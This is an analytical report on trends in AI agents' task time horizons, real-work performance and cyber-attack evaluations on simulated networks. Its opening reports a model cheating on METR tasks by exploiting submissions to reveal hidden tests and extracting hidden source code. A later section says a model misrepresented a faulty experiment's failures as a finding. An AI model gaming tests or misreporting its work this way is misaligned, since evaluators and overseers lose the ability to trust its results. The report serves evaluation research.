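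By mid-2026, how cheating was scored could change a result more than the choice of curve. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally scores such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them leaves several of the most informative long tasks without data and raises the estimate to 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raises it above 270 hours.

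METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest is probably conservative, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

METR also tests only some of the models that companies release. In mid-2026, it still had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it warned readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

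Kinniment and colleagues published results from METR's longer suite in November 2026. Faisal, citing the news outlet The Information, then reported that GPT-6 Astra was among the models that had reached a time horizon of about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so "a week" is usually a researcher's judgement of how long the task would take a person.

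An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in November would mean the limit doubled only about every five months. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and the range for Opus 4.6 is very wide.

### AISI's results on hour-long software tasks

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar rise without fitting a curve. It covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems and groups well-specified software tasks by how long experts think they would take. On tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025.

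METR's data suggest a similar success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, lists o3's time horizons on METR's original suite as 1 hour 32 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve through those two points predicts about 60% success on one-hour tasks and 30% on four-hour tasks. AISI's 40% falls between these predictions, though AISI used its own tests.

### Doubling times for software

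In METR's first trend line, which covers models released between 2019 and 2025, the limit doubles every 196 days, or a little over six months. Every later line is steeper, by an amount that depends on which tasks METR used and which model the line starts from.

| Software results used | Models covered | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 suite, 50% horizon | 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 (95% range 5.3 to 7.3) |
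| 2025 suite, 50% horizon | from 2023 | 5.4 (4.2 to 6.9) |
| Version 1.1, 50% horizon | from 2023 | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.3) |
| 2025 suite, 50% horizon | from 2024 | 3.6 |
| Version 1.1, 50% horizon | from 2024 | 2.9 |
| Version 1.1, 80% horizon | from late 2024 | 4.2 |
| Longer suite, November 2026 | starting date not given | 3.6 |

Over a year, a doubling time of 6.4 months multiplies the horizon by less than four, one of 3.6 months by ten, and one of 2.9 months by 17.

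Version 1.1 gives shorter doubling times because it lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised those of newer models. The two versions' doubling times from 2023 onwards are within each other's error ranges, but those ranges show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so the difference between the doubling times is more meaningful than the overlapping error ranges suggest.

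A few new models can also change the estimated doubling time. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated it at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. By January 2026, METR had added several stronger models from late 2025, and its estimate on the same suite was 109 days for the whole period since 2024.

The November figure of 3.6 months is based on different tasks from METR's shortest January estimate, which was 2.9 months, and may start from a different model. The higher figure therefore does not show that growth had slowed since January.

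The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the gap between them gives a rough estimate of how long models take to become more reliable at a given task. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 18% of its 50% horizon, a gap of about two and a half doublings. If both horizons double every 4.2 months, the best available model would go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time in about ten months.

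### The timed security tasks

AISI applied METR's method to cybersecurity. Its *Trends Report* found that the cyber tasks that models could complete half the time grew from under ten minutes long in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI also sorts its cyber tasks by how much experience they require. Models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks that typically need more than ten years of experience.

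AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* bases its horizons on self-contained exercises in which the agent has to find and exploit a weakness, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon, so its figures look lower than METR's better-known 50% figures.

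AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The cap keeps old and new models comparable, but it makes the new ones look much weaker than they did with 50 million tokens in AISI's study of inference compute. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon therefore measures what it could do reliably on a small token budget.

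In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months. Part of the change comes from different starting points, because the first estimate went back to early 2023 and the second began with the reasoning models of late 2024. Leaving out any single model keeps the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Two models then far exceeded both trends. At 4.7 months per doubling, a horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025 would have grown to about 45 minutes by the end of April 2026. But Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

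The two models' results are near the upper limit of what the suite can measure. Its longest task takes an expert an estimated 12 hours, so it can't show where either model's success rate would start to fall. AISI has few human completion times for the six longest tasks, and a different six might have been harder or easier for AI. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

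In a separate study of cyber tasks, Lyptus Research timed ten professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. That is longer than AISI's revised estimate but shorter than its first one.

Later models have also reached the maximum score on other security tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark. This shows that the model can do everything in the test, but not how much longer or harder a task it could manage, so the result can't be used to extend the cyber trend line.

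### Do the software and cyber trends confirm each other?

AISI compared its 4.7-month doubling time with METR's software results. It calculated that METR's 80% horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. These rates are close to AISI's own partly because of the success rate and starting date AISI chose. METR's 50% horizons since 2024 doubled every 2.9 months on version 1.1.

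The absolute horizons on software and cyber tasks are harder to compare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours on METR's original software suite. Its 80% horizon there would have been between 22 and 31 minutes if the ratio between the two horizons was the same as for GPT-5 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On AISI's cyber suite, its 80% horizon was 16 minutes. The model may have been somewhat weaker at security, but AISI's token cap could explain the whole gap.

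An agent that reverse engineers a program has to read unfamiliar code, write scripts, run them and interpret the errors, as it would when repairing software. An improvement in any of these skills should raise the agent's horizons on both software engineering and cyberattack tasks.

METR's "software" suite also includes cybersecurity tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that some of the tasks that take people a few hours are capture-the-flag contests, and argues that a company could raise a model's METR horizon by training it on such contests. It also suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours because there were only six, most of them were security contests, and Anthropic was cautious about teaching models to hack. If so, Anthropic's caution about cyber training lowered the model's "software" horizon.

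The two trends also share a method and many models. Both are measured on self-contained tasks with clear goals, scored as pass or fail, which is the kind of work that developers can most easily train models on. For long tasks, both rely heavily on estimates of how long the work takes humans. A bias from any of these sources would affect both trends in the same direction.

The agreement is therefore only partly independent. AISI and Lyptus Research timed their own experts, and AISI used its own tasks and a much tighter token budget. This makes it unlikely that the rapid growth merely reflects METR's choice of tasks or the people it hired. The agreement is weaker evidence that the growth extends to messier work in either field.

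### Explanations for the faster growth

Growth sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, in late 2024. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether the speed-up was real. The group fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results on each of four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date.

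Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's 50% horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Across the three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

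This result shows when the change happened but not what caused it. Epoch AI notes that models started to write out their reasoning in the same few months that developers increased reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power to answer. The running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues are more direct evidence that reasoning itself helps with long tasks.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on its fourth measure, which used WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such tight limits. If that is right, the faster growth comes mainly from skills that developers have trained directly, such as using tools and responding to feedback. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a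 change.

AISI gave every model in its cyber suite the same 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so the 4.7-month doubling must have come from models getting better at using those tokens, rather than from evaluators giving newer models more of them. Larger token budgets add to that growth.

Better scaffolds probably explain little of the rise in AISI's cyber horizons, since AISI kept its scaffold simple, but they have mattered more in practice. AISI's *Trends Report* compares the best outside scaffolds with a basic one on the software repairs in SWE-bench. The best scaffolds had their largest advantage in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and the gap has shrunk since. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important or scaffold developers had yet to catch up with the newest models.

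Reinforcement learning is plausibly the main cause, but one forecast based on it predicted faster progress than occurred. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning could bring 50% horizons of eight hours by August 2025. The best measured horizon that month was GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jump. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, so the forecast was less wrong about the direction of progress than about its speed.

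AI systems may now also be speeding up the research that produces their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to internal information. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the speedup was probably due to AI doing AI research. This could help explain growth since late 2025, but not the change a year earlier.

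Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

### Whether the trend can be projected

METR fits an exponential trend because it matched the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve did. In its mid-2026 account of its methods, METR said it had seen no evidence of growth slowing. It added that the data could not reveal a future ceiling, because an S-shaped curve looks exponential early on, so small changes in the results would lead to completely different estimates of where it levels off.

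Forecasts have been both too low and too high. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Weeks later, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. In November, METR reported a 50% horizon of a working week, which is at about the forecast's 80th percentile.

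A faster forecast, by contrast, overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, included a version of the trend in which each doubling takes less time than the last. A commenter on tdo's thread read its curve as reaching four hours by the end of 2025 and noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, still had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour.

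*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase it tenfold by adding 9% to the total. If it already uses half, a tenfold increase requires five and a half times as much compute overall. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, equivalent to tenfold growth a year, shows no sign of the slowdown yet.

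Past growth rates vary enough to give very different forecasts. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months would give a horizon of about ten working weeks after one year and two working years after two. At the older rate of 6.4 months, the horizon would reach about three months of work after two years. Jonas Moss likewise compared growth curves that fit the past equally well but then diverged.

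Progress on test tasks may also be a poor guide to progress on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their employees' real tasks. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam obtained them by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, not by testing the models on METR's tasks.

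Faisal's figures for real work, an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, imply extrapolated horizons of about six to nine hours, which is plausible for models with a 50% horizon of around 40 hours. Naam also uses a reconstruction that puts the best 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours, or 133 to 177 times the companies' figures. That would be two-thirds of a 40-hour 50% horizon, whereas the 80% horizon was 18% of the 50% horizon for GPT-5 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The largest ratios therefore probably exaggerate the gap.

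## How agents do on real and very large software projects

METR measures time horizons on self-contained tasks that a program can score. In ordinary software work, code has to fit into an existing project, meet unwritten requirements and satisfy a reviewer.

### Passing the tests and passing review

In August 2025, METR judged an AI agent's code by both automatic tests and human review. The agent's 18 tasks were changes requested in two open-source projects: 15 in stdlib-js, which has about 8 million lines of code, and three in hypothesis, which has about 100,000. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to make each change, with an average of 1.3 hours. One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji.

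The agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic ReAct scaffold, did not see the tests that the maintainers had written for their own versions. It passed those tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval ±19 points). METR then manually reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks to judge whether the maintainers could merge it into the project without substantial further work. None met that standard, including the four that had passed all the tests.

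| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

Every attempt had at least three of these problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make an attempt ready, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The maintainers took about three times as long as those 26 minutes to write their own versions, so the agent's work still had some value. These estimates are very rough, and the maintainers did not make them.

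The programming itself was no harder than in METR's benchmark. A 38% success rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is close to what a model with a one-hour time horizon should achieve. The agent mostly fell short on things the hidden tests didn't check. A change is ready only if it meets every requirement, so the chance of failure grows with the number of requirements, just as it does with the number of steps. An agent with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of five requirements has only a 33% chance of meeting all five. METR thinks this helps explain why AI tools slowed down experienced developers in an earlier trial on the same kinds of projects.

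The sample was small. Even if 18% of the agent's attempts were good enough to merge, a sample of 15 would have about a 5% chance of including none. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR suggests that a better scaffold or project-specific instructions might have closed some of the gap.

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a later METR finding that human maintainers reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. This doesn't prove that agents had improved since the first study, because even if maintainers would accept half of all test-passing solutions, four out of four would still fail review about 6% of the time. Maintainers also reject code written by people, so a fair comparison would need their rejection rate for human solutions.

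Even a fixed rejection rate has a large effect on a time horizon. If reviewers reject half of the passing solutions at every task length, the agent's success rate cannot exceed 50%. Its 50% horizon for acceptable work is then zero, even though many of its solutions are acceptable.

### Task lengths inside AI companies

AI companies can study agents on much more real work because their own researchers use them all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how long each delegated task would take a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

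OpenAI published a second report under the same main title in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A METR-style logistic curve drawn through the midpoint of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% figures are extrapolated far below two hours, but the second matches the 16 minutes that Faisal reported for OpenAI. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period.

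Google's public findings are less specific about task success. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it does find that agents are automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

Ramez Naam uses data of this kind to argue that forecasters overestimate AI agents. He found that extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as internal ones for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The gaps widen to 111-fold and 114-fold, respectively, for the original *AI 2027* scenario. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. His explanation is that real work is far messier than benchmark tasks.

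The size of the gap depends on the success rate. The 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes is shorter than METR's estimate of about a working week for the best models by a factor of about 18, not 33. That horizon doubles every five months, which is within the range of METR's trend lines. Naam's point about slow growth applies mainly to reliable performance.

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections: that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for the extrapolation, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some real tasks are impossible.

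Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon on real work. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done. If 19% of real tasks fail whatever their length, an agent has to succeed at almost 99% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve with a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, as in the earlier example of a two-hour horizon, this makes the 80% horizon 32 times shorter. Impossible tasks alone could therefore produce almost exactly the gap Naam found for OpenAI, without any difference in ability.

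Impossible tasks probably don't explain the whole gap. With the same slope, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should finish about 90% of possible three-hour tasks. If 19% of tasks were impossible, its overall success rate would be just over 70%, well above OpenAI's 46%. The rate would fall to 46% only if about half of all tasks in that range were impossible.

Human intervention also complicates the comparison. The September report says that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, a 35% success rate without help would mean a total success rate of at least 70%. Some interventions probably rescued a failing agent, but others may have redirected one that would have finished anyway. Nobody can step in during METR's tests, so an agent of the second kind would count as a success there but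 not in the 35%.

The objection about Anthropic is harder to judge, and METR's heavily redacted assessment of the company doesn't resolve it. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This is a looser standard than OpenAI's, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

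OpenAI's October figures are close to METR's original August 2025 estimates for GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%). On this rough comparison, agents' performance on OpenAI's real work was a little over a year behind their performance on benchmark tasks. Todd (2026) similarly argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that AI is a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, but still improving quickly.

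OpenAI's researchers already find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

### Tasks that need judgment

Epoch AI tested agents on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

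When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The experiment still produced numbers, and no error message pointed to the faulty setup. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though Epoch had supplied many examples of its style.

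Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to check its own work.

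Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This somewhat supports two of the objections to Naam's argument. Models with equal scores on the index can differ considerably on real work, and Anthropic's models may be better at such work than OpenAI's.

Models showed a similar weakness in judgment on the open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added to METR's tests in November. Newsroom America reports that the models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short.

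Low scores on this kind of work can rise quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

### Very large projects with an exact goal

Agents have completed much larger projects when the goal was precise. In March 2026, Cotra gave three examples: a web browser, a C compiler, and a version of the game SimCity rewritten for a new system in four days. People working on their own would need many weeks or months for projects like these. The results were not perfect, but Cotra judged that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on work specified this well. The best horizon METR had measured at the time was about 12 hours.

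Compilers are unusually easy to check. A compiler turns the text of a program into instructions that a machine can run, so an agent can compile an existing program with its own compiler and with an established one, then compare what the two versions output. If the outputs differ, the agent knows which program to investigate. An agent rewriting a game can likewise compare its version with the original. Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark also relies on such comparisons, because agents have to rebuild a program from its behaviour. Browsers have detailed public standards, but a program can't as easily check whether a page looks right.

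In each case, people had already decided what the finished program should do. Someone starting a new product has to make those decisions during the project, often after seeing that the first version is wrong.

A project's size may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. Cotra points out that an hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each action depends on everything learned so far. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts that keep affecting one another. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project that takes years nearly always has separate milestones and teams. If large projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with manager agents assigning the pieces and keeping the records.

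Cotra doubts that this will work completely, since people on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that written records don't fully capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. Tom Cunningham, Cotra's colleague at METR, has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person.

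### Feedback matters as well as length

Agents can finish a compiler that would take a person weeks but may fail to design one clear chart, so task length alone can't explain their failures. An agent building a compiler has thousands of chances to find out that something is wrong, but charting software doesn't report that a chart is cluttered.

Feedback helps much more on long tasks than on short ones, as the earlier calculation of compounding errors shows. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right. Without any repairs, it completes a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. If feedback lets it find and fix 99% of its errors, those rates rise to 99.9% and 95%.

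Feedback helps in two ways. During training, models get more practice at work that a program can score. While the agent is working, error messages and failed tests expose its mistakes. METR's study of open-source code suggests that training matters, because the agent never saw the maintainers' tests but still did as well on core functions as the benchmark predicted. The labelled runs that Rahman and colleagues studied support the second effect, since agents recovered far more often from mistakes that tests exposed.

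OpenAI describes a similar pattern in its own research. Employees say that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research systems, where a fix is quick to check because the experiment either starts or crashes again. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. High-level planning, which has no such quick check, still accounts for a tiny share of the text that agents produce.

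Other results from the same company suggest that checkable feedback isn't enough for agents to succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. This code should be easy to check, because a program can measure its speed and compare its output with that of an older version.

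The coding tasks may have been longer or harder, since the comparison between these two figures doesn't control for task length. The quick checks may also miss the most important faults. For example, serving code can work on one machine but fail when thousands of users send requests at once. An agent that sees only the single-machine result gets fast feedback but doesn't learn about the failure under load.

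Telling an agent only whether its solution is right or wrong may not help much either. On SWE-Bench Pro, failing agents kept resubmitting much the same solution even after getting feedback from AISI's scaffold that it was wrong. A failed comparison between two compilers is more useful because it also shows where to look for the error.

Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable basic chart for Epoch on the first try most of the time, even though no simple program can tell whether a chart is good enough to publish. Epoch removed the task from its test and now partly automates that step of its work. The task is short, so the agent has few chances to make a mistake that it can't detect.

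## Tests on simulated network attacks

Like a large software project, an attack on a company's network takes many steps that depend on one another, and a detail missed early can block progress hours later. AISI's 2024 security puzzles tested very little of this. AISI has since built simulated networks on which an agent can attempt a long attack. In December 2026, it reported that two models had beaten the hardest of these networks in every completed run.

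### What single challenges leave out

A capture-the-flag challenge gives the solver one problem that is known to have a solution. An attacker inside a network has to choose which machines to examine without knowing which ones will help the attack progress. Something found on one machine may become useful only many steps later, on another, so the attacker also has to keep good records. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, points out that even expert-level challenges test skills in isolation, while real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks.

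Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a common pattern in which a model does well on individual tasks but fails when it has to put them in order, choose between branches of a plan or recover from its own errors. Irregular argues that single-task tests therefore underestimate the risk. But for a model like this, they would overestimate the risk, because they miss these failures and make the model look more capable than it is.

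Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates for two OpenAI models on both kinds of test:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Whole multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The two models performed almost equally well on individual network tasks, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded more than twice as often on whole scenarios. It still failed 41% of its scenario attempts, despite passing every individual task. It solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so most of these failures were not due to a missing skill. If it attempted each scenario equally often, about three-quarters of its failures came on scenarios it could sometimes finish.

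### AISI's first two ranges

AISI's first range is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. The second, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment.

Both ranges record how many steps an agent completes, whereas AISI's long software tasks of 2024 counted only finished jobs.

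AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones. By April 2026 its estimate was 20 hours, the same as for the longest of its 2024 software tasks. The later steps take much longer than the earlier ones. In AISI's March 2026 study, the best attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert roughly 6 of the 14 hours. Those steps would take about 16 minutes each on average, and the last ten about 48 minutes each. An agent that completes half the steps on average has therefore done much less than half the work.

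### Gains from compute and from newer models

The March study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. AISI found that raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%. It later reported an average of 16 steps for Opus 4.6 at the larger budget, close to the 15.6 that a 59% gain would produce.

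Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of steps, and the gains had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. Based on its two averages, Opus 4.6 gained just under two steps per doubling. AISI notes that increasing the budget takes no particular technical skill. But if the trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need almost 400 times as many tokens to average all 32 steps, or roughly $32,000 per attempt at the prices AISI quoted in July. The real cost could be higher because the last steps are longer, and the model might be unable to complete one of them at any budget.

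Waiting for a better model greatly reduced the number of tokens needed. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens. On the same trend line, Opus 4.6 would have needed about nine times as many tokens to get as far.

Progress on Cooling Tower was slower at first. The newest models in the March study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no attempt got past the third. They were the first models to complete any of the steps reliably. The number of steps is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of ranges, as it is for software tasks.

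### The first complete attacks

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. It did not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary computing, so AISI drew no conclusion about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI then received a version of the same model from later in its development. In May 2026, AISI reported that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

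With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the difference between the two checkpoints on The Last Ones could be chance. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six out of ten with one from about 26% to 88%. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the later checkpoint was stronger.

Because errors compound, even a real doubling would require only a small improvement at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent that raised its accuracy on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would finish 60% of its attempts instead of 30%.

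### Models that anyone can download

The results above come from closed-weight models, which people can use only through the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw it once it is released. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated how long defenders have before a given level of ability becomes available in open-weight models.

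AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated their lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from single security tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even at release, so V4-Pro's lag on whole attacks was more than seven months. AISI gives less weight to results from simulated networks because it has few of them and many single tasks.

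GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. AISI's long software tasks left the same question open in 2024. An answer would help predict what happens next, because a better scaffold might help a model that loses track of its plan but not one that lacks the skill.

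At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would not help much if the model got stuck at the same place every time.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), obtained partial evidence by testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later released the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes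 simulated network attack*.

These are the main results on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens per attempt:

| Model | When released or tested | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | none given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May 2026 | none given | 6 of 10 |
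| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | none |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

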